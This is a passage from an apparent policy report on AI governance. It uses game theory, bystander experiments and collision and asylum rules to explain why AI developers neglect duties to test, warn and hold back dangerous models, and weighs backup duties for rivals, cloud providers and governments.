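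The report's advice on the most serious risks is stricter than current Chinese practice. When harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing before deployment, setting thresholds in advance and keeping the option to roll back or shut down the system. A developer gives up that option when it publishes the weights. If Chinese developers followed the advice literally, they would have to keep their most dangerous models closed, although the report does not draw that conclusion.

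## Why assigned duties go undone, and how backup duties work

A duty can go undone even when a rule assigns it to the right party. That party may find it easier to do nothing, or may think someone else is already dealing with the problem. A backup duty should cover such cases, but the second party can hesitate for the same reasons.

### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game in which a whole group benefits if one member makes a sacrifice. Suppose that *n* developers each know that their models can help an attacker shut down power stations. If any one of them warns the government, the power companies will get help in time, and all the developers will escape the blame and harsh new laws that would follow an attack. Each developer values that outcome at *b*. A developer that gives the warning bears a burden of *c*, in staff time and official scrutiny,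 and *c* is smaller than *b*. The developers decide at the same time, without consulting one another.

Let *q* be the probability that a developer stays silent. A developer that gives the warning gets *b* − *c* for certain. A silent developer gets *b* only if at least one of the others gives the warning, which has a probability of 1 − q^(n−1). Developers will leave the choice to chance only if both options are worth the same to them:

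b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1)), so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

The probability that all *n* developers stay silent is q^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). The table shows the results when the burden of giving a warning (c) is a quarter of its benefit to each developer (b).

| Number of developers | Chance that a given developer warns | Chance that nobody warns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 3 | 50% | 13% |
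| 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |

As the group grows, the chance that no developer gives the warning approaches 25 percent. Each developer's average payoff is *b* − *c*, the same as it would get by giving the warning itself, so it gains nothing from being able to rely on the others.

The game has other equilibria, in which one developer always gives the warning and the rest never do. These are better for the group, but the developers need some way to choose which one gives it, such as a default rule. Once everyone expects developer A to give the warning, A's best move is to give it, because nobody else will. The rule needs no penalty, as long as A gains more from the warning than it loses by giving it.

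That condition often fails for AI developers. Much of the harm from an attack falls on power companies and their customers, so *b* may be smaller than *c*. A developer would then stay silent even if it were the only one that knew. A developer that stays silent may also gain customers if the one that speaks up has to restrict its model. If this raises *c* from a quarter of *b* to half of *b*, the chance that all five developers stay silent rises from 18 to 42 percent.

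The game also assumes that one volunteer is enough. This is roughly true of warning the government, but not of withholding a model, because an attacker can use another developer's model if it is still available.

Real developers have different costs, and the theory can then predict, contrary to what most people would expect, that the one with the lower cost is less likely to act. *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Diekmann 1993) considers two players who each gain 100 if either acts, where acting costs one of them 10 and the other 50. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, the player with the lower cost stays idle half the time and the other only 10 percent of the time. When Diekmann tried the game on students in Mannheim, the opposite happened. Only 5 percent of those with the low cost stayed idle, compared with 81 percent of those with the high cost. The students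 apparently treated the difference in cost as a sign of who should act.

A smaller difference in cost was a much poorer guide to who would act. In groups of five, where acting cost one player 40 and the others 50, only 30 percent of the low-cost players acted, compared with 56 percent of the others. So even without a rule, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost may take on the duty if its advantage is large and obvious. But developers know little about one another's costs, so a rule has to assign the duty.

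### What bystanders do

The best-known evidence comes from *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968). Each student, from New York University, sat alone in a room and discussed personal problems over an intercom with voices that were actually recordings. One voice mentioned having seizures and later began to choke and beg for help. The intercom let only one person speak at a time, so the student couldn't find out what the other listeners were doing.

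| Other listeners, as the student believed | Students who sought help before the voice was cut off | Average time to respond | Chance that at least one listener would help by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column applies the formula that Darley and Latané used for imaginary groups, 1 − (1 − P)^n, where *P* is the share of students who sought help and *n* is the number of listeners. By the time the voice stopped, about two minutes into the seizure, the victim's chances of getting help were nearly the same in all three cases. Having more listeners mainly delayed help. After 45 seconds, a victim with one listener had about an even chance of help, while a victim with five had none.

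The students who did nothing were still concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still deciding whether to help when the experiment ended. A company that spends four weeks "validating and investigating," as OpenAI did after the Medicare break-in, may be similarly undecided.

Later research is more encouraging. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 street conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 91 percent of the conflicts, and each additional bystander made intervention more likely. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) tested a laboratory version of Diekmann's game. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts,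 but contrary to the theory, larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer at all.

One reason may be that some people like to be the one who helps. In *Let Me, or Let George?* (2017), Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo gave $10 to everyone in a group except one member, whom any of the others could help by giving up $1 or $4. Between 15 and 36 percent of participants volunteered as soon as they could. The share was highest when helping cost $1 and the organizers announced the helper's name, and lowest when it cost $4 and helpers stayed anonymous.

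Developers also like credit for responsible behavior, as their announcements show. But a developer that gives a confidential warning gets no public credit and can lose a lot by giving it, the combination that produced the fewest eager volunteers. Developers resemble the students on the intercom more than the people on the street, because they can't see what their competitors are doing about a danger. Neither study tested whether seeing the others explains the difference, but the explanation is plausible and would be easy to act on, since a coordinator could tell each developer that nobody else has responded yet.

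### When nobody knows how much is enough

Holding back is more like a collection that must reach a set total. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested such a problem on 400 students in Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing 10 cents each and up to ten more costing €1 each. Every chip contributed returned 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, everyone lost about €15. The students could announce what they planned to give, but their announcements weren't binding.

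Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold was 150 chips, 18 avoided the loss, even though half of the 20 didn't know exactly how large the loss would be. Another 20 groups knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200, and all of them suffered the loss. They proposed higher targets than the other groups, about 166 chips on average, but contributed fewer than 80.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), a follow-up with 500 students, showed how little uncertainty it takes to cause this. An expensive chip costs its buyer 95 cents, after the 5 cents it returns. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of 10 chips, each additional chip within that range cuts the risk of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. If the range is 20 chips, each additional chip is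 worth only 75 cents. A selfish player stops buying when the range exceeds about 16 chips.

| Threshold | Value to the buyer of one more chip | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15, if it is the last one needed | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | None | 46% |
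| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | None | 18% |

AI developers are probably near the bottom of this table, because they define the same danger differently and nobody knows how much restraint would prevent a disaster. The experiments suggest that under these conditions developers will announce ambitious goals and then do less than they promised, even if they all sincerely fear the outcome.

Better measurement helps only if it is very precise. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had groups play ten rounds and gave some of them better information about the threshold halfway through. Narrowing the estimate to within 30 percent made no difference, while narrowing it to within 10 percent raised contributions but did not reliably prevent the loss.

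Uncertainty also does less damage when people don't have to give up much. In a later experiment with 750 participants, Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, found that uncertainty did not significantly lower contributions when reaching the expected threshold took half of what each player had, but did when it took three-quarters. If developers behave similarly, vague thresholds are a bigger obstacle to a joint pause than to less demanding measures, such as keeping an emergency contact at every rival.

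These players were students with small sums at stake. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modeled two profit-seeking AI companies. In the model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and each company chooses how fast to develop its technology. If the leader gets too far ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The companies race if the risk is low and hold back if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do.

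Two companies could therefore restrain themselves without government intervention, although pausing alone puts a company at a disadvantage. But the model assumes that both companies know how far safety research has progressed and that a disaster would ruin them both. Many disasters, such as an attack on a hospital, would mainly hurt other people. A company that expects to survive such a disaster has less to fear than the companies in the model, which makes racing more likely. Fudenberg and Koh also found that companies have more trouble holding back when they can temporarily hide new capabilities, because one can build a lead before its rival responds.

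### The unilateralist's curse

The opposite failure is for someone to act when they should not. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered groups in which any member can take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. All the members want what is best for the world, but each may misjudge the effects. If the step is harmful, the member who most overestimates its value takes it, and the others' caution does not prevent it.

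Suppose that publishing a discovery would do harm, with a value of −1, and that a developer's estimate of this value is typically off by about 1 in either direction (a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1). A single developer has a 16 percent chance of wrongly judging publication to be beneficial. If five developers have made the same discovery, the chance that at least one of them publishes it is 58 percent. Commercial motives, which the model leaves out, would raise that chance for any step that also brings in customers.

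In the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided to keep it secret. The staff of The Progressive, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy was fueling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues thought it might be too soon to say whether the magazine was wrong. But the magazine's judgment outweighed those of the four governments only because it favored publishing.

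One proposal is that people who could each take the same step alone should talk to the others if they can, and otherwise demand stronger evidence before acting. In one example with two such people, each should act only if they estimate the step's value at 0.54 or more, rather than at anything above zero. With four people, the minimum rises to 1.

The same problem arises in reverse when any member can block a step, as the permanent members of the UN Security Council can. If developers had to agree unanimously before warning anybody, the most reluctant one would decide whether to give the warning.

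The volunteer's dilemma is a reason to encourage people to act, while the unilateralist's curse is a reason to restrain them. A rule can do both by treating actions differently depending on how easy they are to undo. Any developer should be free to send a confidential report to a coordinator, because a mistaken report usually does little damage. A developer should need a second opinion before publishing an attack method or a model's weights, because neither can be taken back. Confidential reports can still do harm, so whoever receives one should check it before acting on it. Amazon's tip about a jailbreak in June 2026, for example, led the government to take two of Anthropic's models out of service.

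### Ships on crossing courses

Sailors have a backup rule that takes effect in stages. Under the 1972 international collision regulations, when two power-driven ships are on crossing courses, the one that sees the other on its right must keep out of the way. The other ship, loosely said to have the right of way, has a duty to hold its course and speed so that the first ship can predict where it will be. If both turned, they might turn toward each other.

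If the first ship doesn't give way, the second ship's duties change:

1. If it doubts that the first ship is doing enough, it must sound at least five short blasts on its whistle.
2. Once it is apparent that the first ship is not taking proper action, the second ship may maneuver to avoid a collision.
3. Once the ships are so close that the first ship can no longer prevent a collision by itself, the second ship must do whatever will best help to avoid one.

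The first ship keeps its own duty throughout, so it can't escape blame by waiting for the second to act. The 1972 rules added the middle stage. Under the previous rules, the second ship had to hold its course until the last stage, when it was often too late to avoid a collision.

Crews still get this wrong. In June 2017, the US Navy destroyer *Fitzgerald* collided with the container ship *ACX Crystal* off Japan, and seven sailors died. The destroyer should have given way, and the National Transportation Safety Board put most of the blame on its crew. But the board also faulted the container ship's watch officer for detecting the destroyer late and doing too little once it was unclear what the destroyer would do.

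The third stage suggests that a backup duty in AI should begin when the time left to prevent harm is shorter than the time the first duty holder needs. Suppose attackers will probably take 20 days to discover what a model can do, and its developer needs 15 days to add safeguards. The developer can prevent the harm by itself only if it starts by day 5. If it hasn't, the duty to cut off dangerous uses should pass to the cloud company that runs the model. The coordinator would have to estimate both times, and should do so cautiously.

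These rules apply to ships that can see each other. In fog, no ship has the right of way. Each must move at a safe speed, and a ship that detects another only by radar must judge for itself whether the two are getting too close and, if so, act in good time. Developers who can't see into each other's laboratories are in a similar position. Until they can, giving each of them a duty to test and slow down is safer than letting one rely on another to give way.

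### Paired instructions in the air

Airliners fly too fast for pilots to work out who should give way. If two of them come dangerously close, their warning systems exchange signals and instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. If both systems choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher identification number switches. This rule is arbitrary, but it resolves the conflict immediately.

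On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Switzerland, working alone, noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the Russian crew got an automatic warning to climb, and the cargo pilots got one to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller, the cargo pilots followed their warning, and the planes collided as both descended. All 71 people on the two planes died.

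The backup system had worked correctly, but a human gave a contradictory order and the rules were unclear about which one to obey. German investigators found that the international rules and the manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory. The danger was already known from January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided after one crew followed a controller and the other followed its warning system. About 100 people were injured. In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization clarified that pilots must follow the warning system even if a controller tells them otherwise.

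Controllers in the German city of Karlsruhe, who could have provided a backup, had also seen the two planes converging. They tried repeatedly to phone their Swiss colleague with a warning, but maintenance work had disrupted the phone lines.

An AI company could easily receive contradictory instructions. A coordinator might ask it to run more tests to find out how far a capability extends, while an intelligence agency asks it to stop, as the NSA reportedly did with cryptography research. A backup rule should establish in advance whose instruction prevails. Having every developer follow the same rule matters more than whose instruction it favors.

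### Asylum and the country of first entry

The European Union's Dublin rules show what happens when the party with the duty doesn't want it. They made one country responsible for each asylum claim. Family ties and visas were considered first, but for people who arrived without permission, responsibility usually fell on the country where they first entered. This put most of the burden on countries such as Greece and Italy, simply because they are on the EU's southern border.

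If someone entered through Italy and applied for asylum in Germany, Germany could ask Italy to take over the claim. If Italy didn't reply in time, its silence counted as consent. Germany then normally had six months to transfer the applicant, and if it didn't, it became responsible for the claim. So some country always had a duty to examine the claim.

But the first country could also escape its duty by stalling for six months. In 2023, Germany made about 74,600 requests of this kind. Other countries agreed to about 55,700 of them, but only about 5,050 transfers took place. Some applicants disappeared or won appeals, and some governments obstructed transfers. In December 2022, Italy asked other countries to suspend nearly all transfers, saying it had no room. Border countries also had a reason not to fingerprint new arrivals, because a fingerprint was the best proof of where someone had first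 entered. A developer that avoids testing because a bad result would create a duty is responding to the same incentive.

In 2011, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Belgium had violated an Afghan man's rights by sending him back to Greece, where asylum seekers lived in degrading conditions. Assigning a duty does little to protect people if whoever holds it can't carry it out. This is also a reason not to rely on a few volunteers to repair widely used software.

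New EU rules replaced the Dublin system in mid-2026. They keep the principle of first entry but generally extend the first country's responsibility from 12 months to 20. In return, the other countries must help those under pressure by taking in some applicants, paying €20,000 for each person they don't take, or offering other support. It is too early to say whether this will lead to more transfers, but it addresses a weakness in the old rules, which gave border countries a duty without the means to perform it. A rule that makes whoever finds a dangerous capability deal with it alone would have the same weakness.

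### Filing responses in advance

Mengesha proposes the Scenario Response Registry, a system of emergency plans that would let developers learn before a crisis what the others intend to do. A public authority would run it, and an independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios. For each scenario, developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state what would cause them to act, what they would do, and what money and staff they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and point out gaps and overlaps. Anyone could read the scenarios, but only the parties concerned could read the plans.

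Such comparisons could expose a volunteer's dilemma before it does harm. Suppose that five developers file plans for a model that can break into power stations, and each writes that it will warn the government only after another developer has confirmed the finding. Each plan looks sensible by itself, but if all five developers follow their plans, nobody will give the first warning. The authority could quickly spot this and ask one of the five to go first.

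Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, public computing power or government contracts. Developers might also deposit a bond and lose it if they fail to act when their own trigger occurs. If acting costs a developer 40 units and benefits it by 10, the bond must be worth more than 30 to change its decision. If the authority would notice only half of all failures, the bond must be worth more than 60.

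The proposal has weaknesses, several of which Mengesha acknowledges. The panel may choose the wrong scenarios, companies may file plans that they can't or won't carry out, and everyone may feel safer than they are. Bonds could also backfire, because a company that would lose money by missing its trigger will want one that is unlikely to occur. The authority could respond by setting some triggers itself. But a basic version is one of the less demanding ideas in this field, since it needs only a list of scenarios, some willing companies, a body to review the plans and regular exercises. Even a few participants would learn something about each other.

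### Government as the last duty holder

If a developer fails to act and its competitors can't force it to, the duty can pass to a government. The clearest example so far is the export-control order that the Commerce Department issued on June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. The order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, out of service.

The order showed that the government can take a model off the market within days, but it was a poor example of a backup rule. Export controls are mainly meant to keep sensitive goods and technology out of foreign hands, so they are a clumsy way to make a company repair its safeguards. The order also applied to only one developer, although OpenAI had a model with comparable hacking skills. Everyone using Anthropic's two models for defense lost them for nearly three weeks.

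That same month, an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly did not require a license. But OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. If the conditions under which the government will step in are secret, a developer can't plan for them, and its competitors can't tell whether the government is dealing with a danger or leaving it to them.

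Congress is considering giving the government clearer powers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) lists three major proposals as of early December, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What it adds | Weakness as a backup |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Reports of incidents | No binding federal safety standards |
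| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before a developer releases an advanced model | A slow regulator would delay safe models too |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

The FRONTIER Act is closest to a true backup, because the developer acts first and the government steps in if the result is dangerous. But without binding standards, the regulator would have trouble showing that a developer had not done enough, and companies could challenge each decision to block a model as arbitrary.

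The MONITOR Act would give the government a duty from the start. An official would have to approve each advanced model before its public release, so nobody would first have to prove that the developer had failed. This is safer if the regulator is competent and well staffed, but it does little about a dangerous model that a developer uses only internally, and the models in the cryptography case were unreleased.

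The SAFE AI Act deals with that problem best, because its evaluators would already be inside the companies before any release. Its liability rule is narrower, since it covers only unintended actions and so apparently excludes attacks that a user asks for. The 18-month delay is also a serious drawback. OpenAI matched much of Mythos Preview's hacking ability in about three weeks, so the same thing could happen several times before the delay ends.

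None of the three could control copies of a model that people have already downloaded, or force a foreign developer to withhold a model in its own country. In those cases, the government's last duty is to help the owners of exposed systems repair them.

### Evidence that a developer has failed to act

Every backup duty needs a trigger that people can recognize. An officer at sea can see whether the other ship is turning, but nobody outside an AI company can see it decide to do nothing. A rule therefore has to specify what would count as evidence of that decision, which differs for each duty.

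| Duty | Evidence of failure | Who could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The developer files no result by the deadline, or an outside tester easily finds an ability that it reported as absent | A coordinator or outside evaluators |
| Telling | Dated records show that staff knew of the capability, and the developer sent no report in time | Evaluators inside the company, a whistleblower or a court |
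| Holding back | After the deadline, outsiders can still get the model to do the dangerous task | Anyone with access to the model |
| Repairing | The developer issues no fix for its own exposed product and gives no reason | The product's users |
| Paying | The developer misses a payment that a law or contract requires | The fund or the party it owes |

Failures to tell are the hardest to detect because the evidence is inside the company, so embedded evaluators and whistleblower protection matter more for this duty than for the others. Failures to hold back are easier to prove, at least for a public model, because a tester can repeat the dangerous task the day after the deadline.

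Harm alone shouldn't count as proof that a developer neglected its duty, because a determined attacker may get past good safeguards. A lack of harm doesn't prove that a developer was careful either, since a careless one may be lucky for years. Disagreement shouldn't count as neglect. A developer that replies on time that its model lacks the capability, and provides test results that others can check, has done its duty even if it later turns out to be wrong. The coordinator also has to be sure that the warning arrived. OpenAI sent its notice about the Medicare break-in to a mailbox that staff checked once a day, and a developer could miss a warning the same way. A rule could start the response period only when a named person at the company confirms receipt, and require every developer to have someone available to confirm at any hour.

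The Dublin rules offer a good way to treat the remaining case, in which a developer doesn't respond. If a developer doesn't answer a confirmed warning within, say, 72 hours, the coordinator would presume that its model has the capability. The developer's cloud provider would then have to restrict the dangerous uses until the developer showed otherwise. A developer could no longer gain time by not testing, and testing would become the quickest way to lift the restrictions. The presumption would sometimes be wrong, and an innocent company would lose a few days of business, so the coordinator should apply it only to warnings it has already checked.
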